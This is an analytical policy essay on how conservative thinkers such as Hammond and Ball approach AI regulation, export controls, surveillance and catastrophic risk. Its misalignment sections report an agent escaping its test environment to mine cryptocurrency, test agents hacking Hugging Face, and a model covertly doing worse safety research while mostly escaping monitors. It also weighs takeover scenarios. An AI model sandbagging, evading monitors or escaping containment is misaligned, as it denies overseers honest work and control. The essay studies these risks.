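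He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace work is design, testing and paperwork. The leading country could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a nuclear strike to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against launching one.

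Pimpale explains the change with a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender loses. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000, the defender wins. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. This would not reverse the ratio, but it would still be a large change, because a richer country could then win by outspending its rival.

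Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Research and administration make up about half of spending at one launch company Pimpale examines and 70 per cent at another. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by the same proportions, but a tenfold saving requires a 90 per cent cut. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

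Governments will act on what they fear, so the danger does not depend entirely on whether these calculations are right. A country that expects to lose its deterrent may build more warheads, prepare to launch on warning, or sabotage its rival's data centres and chip supply. It could propose a treaty, but Pimpale thinks the leading country would have little reason to sign one.

Pimpale's argument raises a problem for FAI's own programme. King and Hammond want the gap in computing power to grow, but he warns that a nuclear power that is behind may attack the source of such a gap. Both could be right, since falling behind China might be worse for America than a tense lead. But then the controls would have to come with some way to reassure China, and the case for the MATCH Act does not include one.

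### Conditions for intervention

These writers accept a strong state in particular cases because a foreign rival would benefit if the government did nothing, because the measure affects only a few companies, or because the government can use a power it already has without creating a new regulator. The table shows how far each reason applies to each measure.

| Measure | Aimed at a foreign rival | Few companies affected | Existing legal power | Status in December 2026 |
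|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | At first | Yes | In force, with stricter bills pending |
| MATCH Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Planned for the defence bill |
| Model theft bill | Yes | Mostly foreign attackers | Partly | Approved by a House committee |
| Reports under the Defense Production Act | Partly | Yes | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Manhattan Project for safety | No | Yes | No | Never adopted |
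| Robots and data centres | Yes | Funding, few new duties | Needs money from Congress | Early proposals |

Hammond's Manhattan Project meets only one condition, so at least in 2023 he would accept compulsion without a foreign enemy. The red tier was also stricter than most later safety bills, since it barred companies from doing some research in their own buildings. In the same essay he rejected "sweeping licensing requirements". He could reply that his plan covered a few experiments and left ordinary products alone, but companies would still have needed the government's permission to do that research.

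Export controls are a kind of precautionary regulation, because officials can refuse a licence without showing that a particular chip would end up in a weapon. Officials also know little about what effects the controls will have, as the dispute between Sacks and Hammond shows. The controls can lock in a bad outcome if they help Huawei grow into a strong competitor. If ignorance and lock-in are good reasons to avoid early safety rules, they are also reasons to avoid early chip controls.

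The condition about small numbers is also weakening. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on computing power cannot work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. The November rule fits his prediction, since controls that began with chip sales now require foreign data centres to identify their customers. Licensing has also been open to political pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Ball fears that an AI safety regulator would give in to similar pressure.

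Exports should be treated differently for two good reasons. American courts and insurers can pressure an American developer, but they have almost no influence over the Chinese army. Officials can also count chips and lithography machines, but they cannot yet measure whether a model is safe. These reasons count against a law such as SB 1047, which would have required officials to judge a company's safeguards. Colorado's discrimination law meets none of the conditions in the table.

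A duty to protect model weights from theft fits much better. It would apply to a few companies, and the government has long experience of guarding secrets. It would also keep the weights from a foreign rival. Without it, a government could stop a shipment of H200s but leave the weights, which may be more valuable, poorly guarded. Yet Ball also opposed mandatory security standards, because of his argument from ignorance. That argument is weaker for locks, staff vetting and network security than for the behaviour of future models.

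The same logic could also apply to open models, though Ball and Hammond would find it harder to agree about them. A developer that publishes its model's weights makes them available to everyone, so China would not need to steal them. Hammond's orange tier would have forbidden publishing the weights of models stronger than GPT-4. Ball values open models because they may keep a few giant companies from dominating AI, so he would have to decide whether that matters more than keeping the strongest ones from a rival.

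## Misalignment and catastrophic risk

Guarding a model's weights keeps rivals and thieves from getting the model, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving when its owner uses it. Hammond and Ball both think a model could misbehave this way, but Hammond worries more that AI will break the institutions people would need to control it. Ball worries more about people who might use AI to start a pandemic or attack vital computer systems.

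### Hammond's order of risks

Hammond's timetable in "AI and Leviathan", a Foundation for American Innovation essay, has the federal government regulating frontier AI developers around 2030. Those rules fail once very powerful computers become commonplace, and private infrastructure companies end up deciding which AI systems may run. The timetable ends with a short story set just before 2045, when much of the United States has split into private cities and lawless countryside. In a private city in Solano County, California, engineers have finished the first big training run for a superintelligence. They know the danger but want to switch it on anyway, and nobody is left to stop them.

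Hammond concludes that the order in which AI risks arrive matters. AI in the 2030s may make extinction more likely without killing anyone, because it weakens the governments people would need later. As an invented example, suppose a working government would stop nine out of ten reckless projects and a broken one would stop only two. The chance that a given reckless project goes ahead would rise from 10 to 80 per cent, even though the AI is no more dangerous.

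This is a strong reason to protect institutions, but it is hard to reconcile with waiting to regulate. If governments will be weaker in ten years, they should use their strength now to make the rules they expect to need. Hammond can partly answer this objection, because by 2025 he wanted stricter safety rules for AI laboratories. Ball would find it harder to answer, because he would rather wait until people understand the technology.

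Hammond also thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it obeyed its owner. He gave the Center for Humane Technology the example of a man who has an AI agent copy itself and constantly harass his former girlfriend. The agent does exactly what he asks, so making it more obedient would not help her. A superintelligence with a cruel or reckless owner would pose the same problem on a far larger scale.

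He does not accept that anyone has to build one. In the same interview he said that machine learning could improve weather forecasts, protein research and routine office work, but he saw little market demand for a single agent far superior to people in every way. He thought that if one appeared, it would be because the heads of a few companies wanted it. So few organisations could build such a system that they should, at least in theory, be able to agree on limits, as governments have for nuclear and biological weapons.

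Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes a similar view to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks that developers can steer progress but have so far steered it largely towards recursive self-improvement. That weakens Hammond's point about demand, because a company may not want superintelligence for its own sake but still has good commercial reasons to automate its research before a rival does, which could produce superintelligence anyway.

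### Does alignment get easier with scale?

In his 2023 scenario, Hammond expected alignment to get "easier with scale" by about 2030 and the largest models to be highly controllable. By mid-2025 he thought this was already happening, since the largest language models were far easier to control than those of two or three years earlier. But developers were turning to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and he expected this to cause a set of new problems.

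When an interviewer pointed out that OpenAI's o3 deceived people more than earlier models had, Hammond replied that none of these problems was insurmountable. He expected a few "rogue AIs" to shut down a pipeline or carry out a ransomware attack, but he thought basic access controls could keep agents in check even if nobody fully understood the agents' inner workings. His 2026 comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice suggests he has become less relaxed, although he does not seem to have withdrawn the forecast.

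A larger model usually understands requests better and follows them more reliably, as Hammond had noticed, but its work may also be harder for people to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have not really faced this difficulty yet, because reviewers can still read and understand what current models do, though they sometimes need another model's help with long records. If so, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence of how models will behave when people can no longer check their work.

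Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, replied that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He does not think one new model could suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his reasons: a new model needs a lot of capital, it improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Ball similarly expects people to "muddle through" without fully solving alignment. This is a better reason for optimism than Hammond's, because it does not require each model to be more obedient than the last. But developers can learn from a model's failures only if they notice them, and those failures may be harder to notice than a fallen bridge.

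### Why Ball doubts an AI takeover

Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely, but he told 80,000 Hours that he doubts it would be almost godlike, able to design nanomachines purely by thinking. He also thought an AI that wanted power would have little reason to fight for it, because war is expensive and destroys wealth. In his view, the most successful conquerors of modern times have been companies, so such an AI would probably try to create enormous economic value.

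He conceded that it might then be very hard to tell whether anyone had solved the alignment problem, since AI would be creating wealth either way. This is a large concession, because years of good results do not show that an AI is safe if a misaligned one would also behave like a successful business for that long.

In his spring 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year he first worked out these views, Ball argues that a misaligned AI that tried to take over the world would fail even without safeguards against it. He relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes, no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself. For example, Ball thinks no intelligence, however great, could look at a dry planet about to get rain and work out exactly where every river and lake will be in fifty years. He thinks biology and economies are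 often like this, so even a superintelligence would need experiments, which take time and money.

Ball lists four obstacles to an AI takeover. The AI would need capital, and it would have to deal with complex systems it could not predict. It would also need knowledge that people hide or have never written down, such as the shared expertise inside the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Finally, it would keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. He thinks an AI might get past any one of these obstacles, but not all of them together.

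*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, accepts that intelligence has limits but disputes each obstacle Ball raises. It describes an experimental agent called ROME, which broke out of its test environment during training in March 2026 and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. As evidence that even TSMC's secrets leak, it cites nine of the company's engineers who took more than 1,000 photos of confidential chip diagrams. It argues that an AI would only have to handle complex systems better than people do, not predict them perfectly, and that human overseers could stop it only if they knew what they were dealing with and it could not deceive them. The essay imagines 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, which together would do about 274 years of thinking in a day.

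Ball is more convincing about science, because 274 years of thought would not make a cell culture grow faster. The reply is more convincing about hacking, fraud and persuasion, which need few slow experiments. Ball's case is therefore weaker against an AI that can get people and computers to work for it than against one that has to invent new weapons. He writes that he would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could master molecular nanotechnology overnight, so he and the people he calls "doomers" disagree mainly about what intelligence can do.

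Ball worries more about a gradual loss of control, which would not require AI to rebel. In 2025 he described a future in which AI does nearly all the thinking, a few people collect rents, and the rest live mostly by doing things for one another. He returned to the subject in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that much of the AI industry privately thinks machines will inevitably come to run companies and governments, and that he detested this sense of inevitability. He took some comfort from the labour market, which had held up better than people with this view would have predicted. But he admitted that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to be abandoned.

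### Recursive self-improvement

How long people would have to react depends largely on recursive self-improvement. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball (2026) wrote that the leading American laboratories had begun to automate large parts of their research. He expected each laboratory's workforce, including AI agents, to grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands.

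To show why the effect is hard to predict, he imagines a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 look for small gains in efficiency and 200 investigate new approaches. Dario Amodei has said that efficiency gains let a laboratory get about four times as much from the same computing power each year. If automated researchers increase that multiplier by a fifth, it becomes 4.8. If they double it, it becomes 8, and if ten times as many researchers find ten times as much, it becomes 40. Over two years, the total gain would be 16 times without automation, and about 23, 64 or 1,600 times in these three cases.

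Ball thinks the highest figure is unlikely. Human researchers may already have found most of the practical improvements, and laboratories would still have to argue over who gets the computing power. Some new approaches would also need data from the physical world that automated researchers cannot collect, such as recordings of people doing manual work, which are used to train robots.

A week later, in the second part of the essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball described two extreme cases of how automated research could speed up AI progress. Developers once released new models every six to nine months, and the arrival of reasoning models shortened this to three or four. In the cautious case, automated research brings noticeably better models every one or two months. In the other, AI solves one hard research problem after another, and superintelligence follows within a few months to a couple of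 years. Ball thinks either is possible but something in between is most likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who believes in the more extreme case, clarified in the comments that the months or years should be counted from when automated research begins in earnest, which he did not think had happened. He estimated that AI was speeding up research by less than 50 per cent overall, so a year's work would still take more than eight months. He expected the dramatic acceleration only around the time AI could do all of the research, which he thought was probably some years away but might come in 2026.

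Full automation matters because any work left to people limits how fast research can go. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times faster. That limit disappears only when AI takes over the last tenth, and even then the laboratory may run short of computing power.

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, some observers see the present situation as the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, while others see people using better tools. Mowshowitz writes that by September 2026, Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years because of OpenAI's internal results.

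One reservation Ball gave in a 2025 interview was that it would be a long time before a model could have a big idea and pursue it for weeks or months. He also predicted that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without any new architecture, and in November 2026 mathematicians had a proof made with AI. Mathematics is easier to check than AI research and needs less computing power for each experiment, so the proof does not settle the question. But it suggests that a shortage of ideas will hold AI back for less time than Ball expected.

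### Biological misuse and layers of defence

Ball has no doubt that people could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, and his most detailed plan is for a pandemic. He told 80,000 Hours that he would use several defences because any one of them can fail. Developers would monitor how people use their models, refer suspicious cases to human staff and have a quick way to contact the police. Companies that make DNA to order would screen the sequences and check who was buying them. Ball compares this to the way the payments company Stripe weighs many signs of fraud and can ask a suspicious customer for more proof before accepting or refusing a payment. If an attacker still got past these checks, routine testing for new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and fast vaccine production would limit the damage.

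Suppose, with invented figures, that three barriers each stop 80 per cent of attempts. Suppose also that they are independent, so getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 get past the first barrier, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. Together the barriers let through 0.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for a single barrier.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers can defeat all three barriers in the same way, perhaps with the stolen identity of a real virologist. Each barrier, tested alone, still stops 800 attempts and lets through 200, made up of the 100 attackers with the stolen identity and 100 of the other 900. If the barriers are independent for those 900, only about one of them gets past all three. Together with the 100 who use the stolen identity, about 101 attackers succeed, or 10 per cent. That is more than twelve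 times as many as before, and testing each barrier separately would not have revealed the difference.

The number of attempts also matters. If AI made attempts so easy that their number rose tenfold, independent barriers would let 80 attempts through instead of 8, and a single success could start a pandemic.

Ball's plan handles shared weaknesses fairly well because its defences differ in kind. A false identity might fool both an AI developer and a DNA company, but it would not affect an air filter. Monitoring models is a weaker layer because a developer cannot see what people do with an open model on their own computers. Wiblin suggested a partial remedy. A developer would train a large model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses, train a smaller model on its answers, and publish only the smaller one, which would have had no chance to learn the dangerous material. Ball thought this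 more plausible for biology than for hacking, but did not know whether it would work at scale. He was willing to accept some remaining risk because preventing anyone from building a dangerous open model would require massive government intrusion into private life.

The same arithmetic weakens Ball's argument that an AI takeover is unlikely, which also relies on a combination of obstacles. An AI that was very good at deceiving people could use that one skill to raise money, obtain secrets and mislead its overseers, so the obstacles would tend to fail together.

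### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, The Harvard Crimson reports. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap.

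These results count against a simple version of "easier with scale", since a newer and more capable model behaved worse than an older one. But they do not isolate the effect of size, because the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the method Hammond had reservations about in 2025, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Hammond could also point out that his forecast runs to 2031. However, frontier developers now depend on reinforcement learning, so it would help little if alignment got easier only without it.

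The November report is also a problem for the argument that developers can learn from their failures, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Mowshowitz had already called Astra's lack of "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) alarming in September. The drop in the model's performance was associated with its ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did poor work without telling the people who relied on it.

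None of this undermines Ball's argument against a takeover, because he already assumes that the AI is misaligned. He predicted in his Harvard lecture that AI security incidents would get worse in "severity, scale, and speed". The lecture came after the Hugging Face attack and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but before the November report. Neither he nor Hammond appears to have responded directly to the report's findings.

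### From a real risk to trusting the companies

In February 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that trusting the laboratories, with outside checks to follow, was "the best option on the table". That makes sense only if the laboratories want to find problems, can find them, and have time to correct any they miss. Ball thinks companies want to solve alignment because it makes their products more useful. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* replies that this gives them a reason to work on control, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons, because they can demonstrate it to customers. Nobody can yet demonstrate that a model will behave well when it thinks no one is watching. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but it was one decision, and a competitor might have decided differently.

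The November report casts more doubt on whether laboratories can find the problems. OpenAI discovered the gap only after staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Independent verifiers who relied on such a model might not realise that it was doing their work badly.

In Ball's most extreme case, superintelligence could arrive before independent verification is ready. Pachocki does not think his own company, OpenAI, can manage the risk alone. Mowshowitz reports that Pachocki promised OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but also called for wider measures, including international coordination, to enforce formal safety standards.

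Ball's best defence is that stronger measures could be worse. He said in 2025 that if a rogue AI were the main threat, governments would have to track computing power worldwide and license it like uranium, which would mean far more surveillance than people are used to. Wiblin, who put the risk of a rogue AI at around 10 per cent, answered that much less burdensome measures would reduce it, such as companies studying how models work inside, disclosing more about them and using AI to monitor other AI. Ball agreed that these were worth doing, so even by his account governments have options between trusting the companies and controlling every large computer.

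Ball's Harvard lecture also weakens the case for waiting. In it he predicted that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis", but his case for waiting depends on officials making better rules once they know more. After a disaster they would know more but be in a hurry, and a frightened legislature is more likely to pass the sweeping, permanent rules that Ball fears. Someone who expects a crisis has good reason to want modest rules in place beforehand. For example, a law could require developers to report promptly when they find a model secretly doing poor work, without prescribing a fix.

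## Surveillance, concentrated power and who controls the strongest AI

After an AI disaster, frightened legislators would probably want more surveillance, and AI would make it cheap. Some of the danger would exist even without new laws. Ball and Hammond both want a government that can use AI well, so they also have to explain what would keep it from using AI against its citizens.

### When every offence is detected

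Hammond warned in 2024 that laws written for imperfect enforcement become much harsher once AI detects nearly every breach. He discussed this again with Forethought.

Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit 200 times a year, usually by a few miles an hour, and the fine is $200. If the police detect 1 per cent of offences, she pays $400 a year. If cameras and software detect all of them, she owes $40,000 for the same driving. She would slow down, but even if she cut her offences to ten a year, she would pay $2,000, five times as much as before, despite driving far more carefully.

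The legislature could cut the fine to $2, so that she would again pay $400 for driving as she originally did. Full enforcement might then be an improvement, because fewer crashes would happen and the police could no longer stop some drivers and let others go. But city officials who have started to collect the larger sum will not want to give it up, and some penalties, such as deportation or a criminal record, are hard to reduce a hundredfold.

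A government could also detect every offence and punish selectively. If every driver has 200 offences on record, an official who wants to harass a journalist can always find a genuine one to use against her. The courts would give her little protection, since she did break the law.

Cameras can catch speeding because it happens on public roads. To enforce other laws this thoroughly, a government would need to know what people do elsewhere. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball described a legal way to find out to the political scientist Yascha Mounk. American agencies generally need a warrant to tap someone's phone, but they can often buy personal data from companies, and analysing that data does not count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws. The cost of an analyst's time protected most people. If an analyst who costs $150,000 a year can follow 50 people, that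 is $3,000 each, too much to spend on someone of no particular interest. If AI agents can do the work for $3 a person, the same budget covers 50,000 people.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

This gap in the law helped cause a dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds and kills people with no human involved. The Trump administration accepted both limits when it expanded the agreement in July 2025.

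That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of seeing how the military used Claude or stopping a forbidden use. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* identifies the surveillance of Americans with commercially available data as the issue that finally ended the relationship.

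On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. The second threat also shows the risk Hammond took in 2024 when he accepted the act as a basis for safety reports.

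After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A formal designation followed in early March, under powers Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had not given it a proper chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The Department had originally warned that Anthropic might disable Claude through a backdoor during a war. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing instead that it did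 not trust the company. The Department's own conduct also counted against it, because the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. But unpredictability would be a reason to exclude every frontier model, including any the Department bought instead, so most of the case against Anthropic in particular has to rest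 on the lack of trust.

Both rulings can stand, because they concern different laws. Lin rejected the broad bans, while the Washington court let the Department keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

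Meanwhile, the government has kept working with the company. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### Elected officials and private vetoes

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, filed the only brief on the government's side in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company building its product into military systems and then keeping a "private veto over lawful operations", because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president.

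Ball concedes much of this in "Clawed", his March 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, where he distinguishes between technical and policy limits. A fighter jet's manufacturer sets a technical limit when it certifies the jet only up to a certain altitude because it might fail above that, and a policy limit when it tells the air force that it may not fly higher. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms felt more like policy limits, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. In his view, a country that wants to ban mass surveillance should pass a law.

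He objects to the government's response. The Department could have cancelled the contract and written a procurement rule to stop its other contractors from accepting such terms from their own suppliers. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have prevented Anthropic from buying chips or renting cloud computing, and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in it. Ball called this an attempt at "corporate murder", although he doubted that Hegseth had the power to do it, and Lin later ruled that Hegseth did not. Ball argues that private property means very little if the government can destroy a company for refusing its terms. He compares it to the military demanding that Google sell it everyone's searches, and blacklisting the company if it refused. He also expected investors to charge AI companies more for capital, and foreign customers to look for alternatives to American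 AI.

Ball is right that the Department had milder options. Another weakness in the government's case is that a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not protect people from the analysis of purchased data, because such analysis is largely legal. And if elected officials should decide, that includes Congress, which has not yet decided.

Mounk raised the harder objection that someone who thinks superintelligence is close has a much better reason to refuse private control of it than someone who thinks AI is an ordinary product. Ball had already remarked that the administration takes the second view, which makes its decision more confusing. But Ball thinks something like superintelligence is close, so the objection applies more to him than to the officials he criticises. He still told Mounk that such systems should stay in private hands.

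Ball and FAI both signed a brief supporting Anthropic, and both have some ties to the industry. According to Drayson, FAI has worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle free expression. Ball later joined OpenAI, which had announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic and so gained from the decision he had condemned.

### Dillingham's surveillance deal

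Blaine Dillingham, who leads work on surveillance at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), wants Congress to close the gap that Anthropic tried to cover by contract. In FAI's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), he gives examples of the data officials already buy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for location data from tens of millions of phones, to check whether people obeyed curfews and to track visits to schools. A California county used such data to count churchgoers and could tell which building on a church's property each had entered.

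In late June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make Google hand over someone's location history. The ruling did not cover buying the same information from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), Dillingham recommends the bill of the same name as a way to limit concentrated power without slowing AI, since it restricts only what the government may collect. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill in March with allies in the House. It would stop the federal government from buying Americans' data without a warrant. Federal police would also need a warrant to get location data or to compel a company to disclose someone's browsing history or chatbot conversations.

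The bill also covers Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect overseas foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies inevitably pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them. The bill would require a warrant for those searches too, except in emergencies, and would renew Section 702 for four years, according to *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* from Rep. Lofgren's office.

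Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, after Congress failed to extend it. An earlier court order let existing surveillance continue until about March 2027, but the agencies could not add new foreign targets. In July, Dillingham proposed a bargain in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* (2026). Privacy advocates would get both warrant rules, and the security agencies would get a renewal lasting several years and fewer internal procedures. There may be enough votes for this, since in 2024 the House passed a ban on buying data, and a warrant rule for Section 702 searches failed there on a tie of 212 to 212.

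The bargain suits the CIA better than the FBI. Dillingham expects the warrant rule to affect the CIA little because it mostly studies foreigners, but the FBI often searches for Americans and would lose a power it values. He therefore relies on President Trump to overrule the bureau. He does not name the internal procedures he would cut, so it is hard to judge what the agencies would gain or whether those procedures protect anyone.

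The bill would make the cheap analysis that Ball describes harder by cutting off much of the data it uses. But its ban on buying data applies only to federal agencies, so the California county could probably keep counting churchgoers. The bill also would not stop a state from installing speed cameras everywhere, or an agency from analysing records it already holds. Hammond's Estonian model would make those records more useful, since the connections that spare a claimant from filling in forms could also help an official assemble a file on her. Dillingham acknowledges that a company could also still volunteer data other than location without a warrant. An AI developer that wanted to please an administration might therefore hand over its users' conversations.

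### Companies stronger than governments

Ball wants to limit state power by keeping the strongest AI in private hands, with fairly light regulation. He asked Mounk to imagine a government that owned every bank and could see and control all spending. Most people would feel they had lost their practical liberty, and he thinks government-owned AI would have the same effect, because people increasingly use AI to think and express themselves. In "Clawed" he warns against assuming that government control of AI is the same as democratic control.

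That is a good argument against state ownership, but it does not show that private control is democratic. Mounk feared that a few executives might control technology on which the country's defence depends. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for that fear. The government cut Anthropic off from federal work within days, but several weeks later it was discussing how to use Mythos. If one model were far ahead of the others, officials might have to accept its developer's terms.

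Competition makes this less likely. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. But competition also makes companies a poor check on the state. Suppose the government wants to do something dangerous and can ask five developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. It would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one willing supplier. The developers could prevent this by agreeing to refuse together, but then they would have the joint veto that Thayer objects to.

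The writers' proposals against corporate power are less developed than those against state power. Ball hopes that open models will keep a few companies from dominating. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarises a March interview in which he suggested supervising AI developers as companies, much as regulators supervise banks. In an emergency, he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority on computing power, so it would not need to seize a developer. But bank supervision is fairly demanding. Examiners inspect American banks regularly, and banks have to report suspicious transactions. Hammond wants stricter oversight of the laboratories, which would make it harder for them to ignore the state but would not stop one of them from getting far ahead of the others.

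### Private governance between the two

Ball hopes that private verifiers, standing between the government and the developers, will limit the power of both. A verifier that publishes its findings reduces a developer's power, because customers, courts and legislators no longer have to rely on the company's own claims. Whether it also limits the government depends on how easily officials can punish the verifier.

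In Ball's design, the government charters the verifiers. An administration that disliked a report on its preferred supplier could threaten to revoke the verifier's charter, and a small verifier would be less able than Anthropic to pay for months of litigation. Verifiers would also have little reason to check a model for hidden loyalty to the officials who charter them. Having several verifiers would help only if the same officials could not revoke all their charters.

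Private governance can also increase the power of companies. If insurers and large customers refuse to deal with an unverified developer, the verifiers are effectively issuing licences. Lin ruled against Hegseth partly because the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, but the amendment does not generally bind private bodies, so a verifier might be able to reject a developer for its politics without breaking the law. Hammond predicts that intrusive monitoring will move to private organisations, against which people have fewer rights. Anthropic's terms of use were also private rules, and people who welcomed their limits on surveillance would have had no vote if the company had chosen worse ones.

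The risk is smallest if verifiers can publish their findings but only a court can block a release, because a judge has to hear the developer and give reasons, and the developer can appeal. Congress could similarly protect verifiers by writing the grounds for revoking a charter into law and letting a verifier keep working while it challenges the decision. Anthropic sought this kind of protection in March by asking for its exclusion to be suspended during the lawsuit, but the appeals court refused in April.

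## Disagreement on the right over AGI and regulation

Free-market conservatives want the state to do less about AI than Ball and Hammond would accept, and populist conservatives want it to do much more. Free-market writers mostly worry about how officials would use new powers, while populists worry about what AI companies will do to children, workers and families.

### What the free-market writers dispute

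Someone who opposes AI rules on free-market grounds might believe that AGI is far away, that it is near but markets will adapt, or that officials will abuse any power they get over it. New AI models are evidence about the timing. We can learn whether markets are adapting from data on jobs, wages and businesses, and whether officials abuse their powers from how they use them.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) wrote in July 2026 that AGI and superintelligence could arrive "sooner rather than later" (Pethokoukis 2026, *FP! Week In Review #41*). He objected to the economics of "AI 2040", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. In it, the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. At those rates, the economy would become about 48 times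 as large. Pethokoukis thinks the public would rebel long before that, and points out that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

His argument is about growth, so it offers little reassurance about security. An AI system could break into a power grid while the economy grew at 3 per cent. His argument also relies on the obstacles Hammond complains about. If frightened voters and old laws keep AI out of most workplaces, the economy will change slowly because markets cannot adapt.

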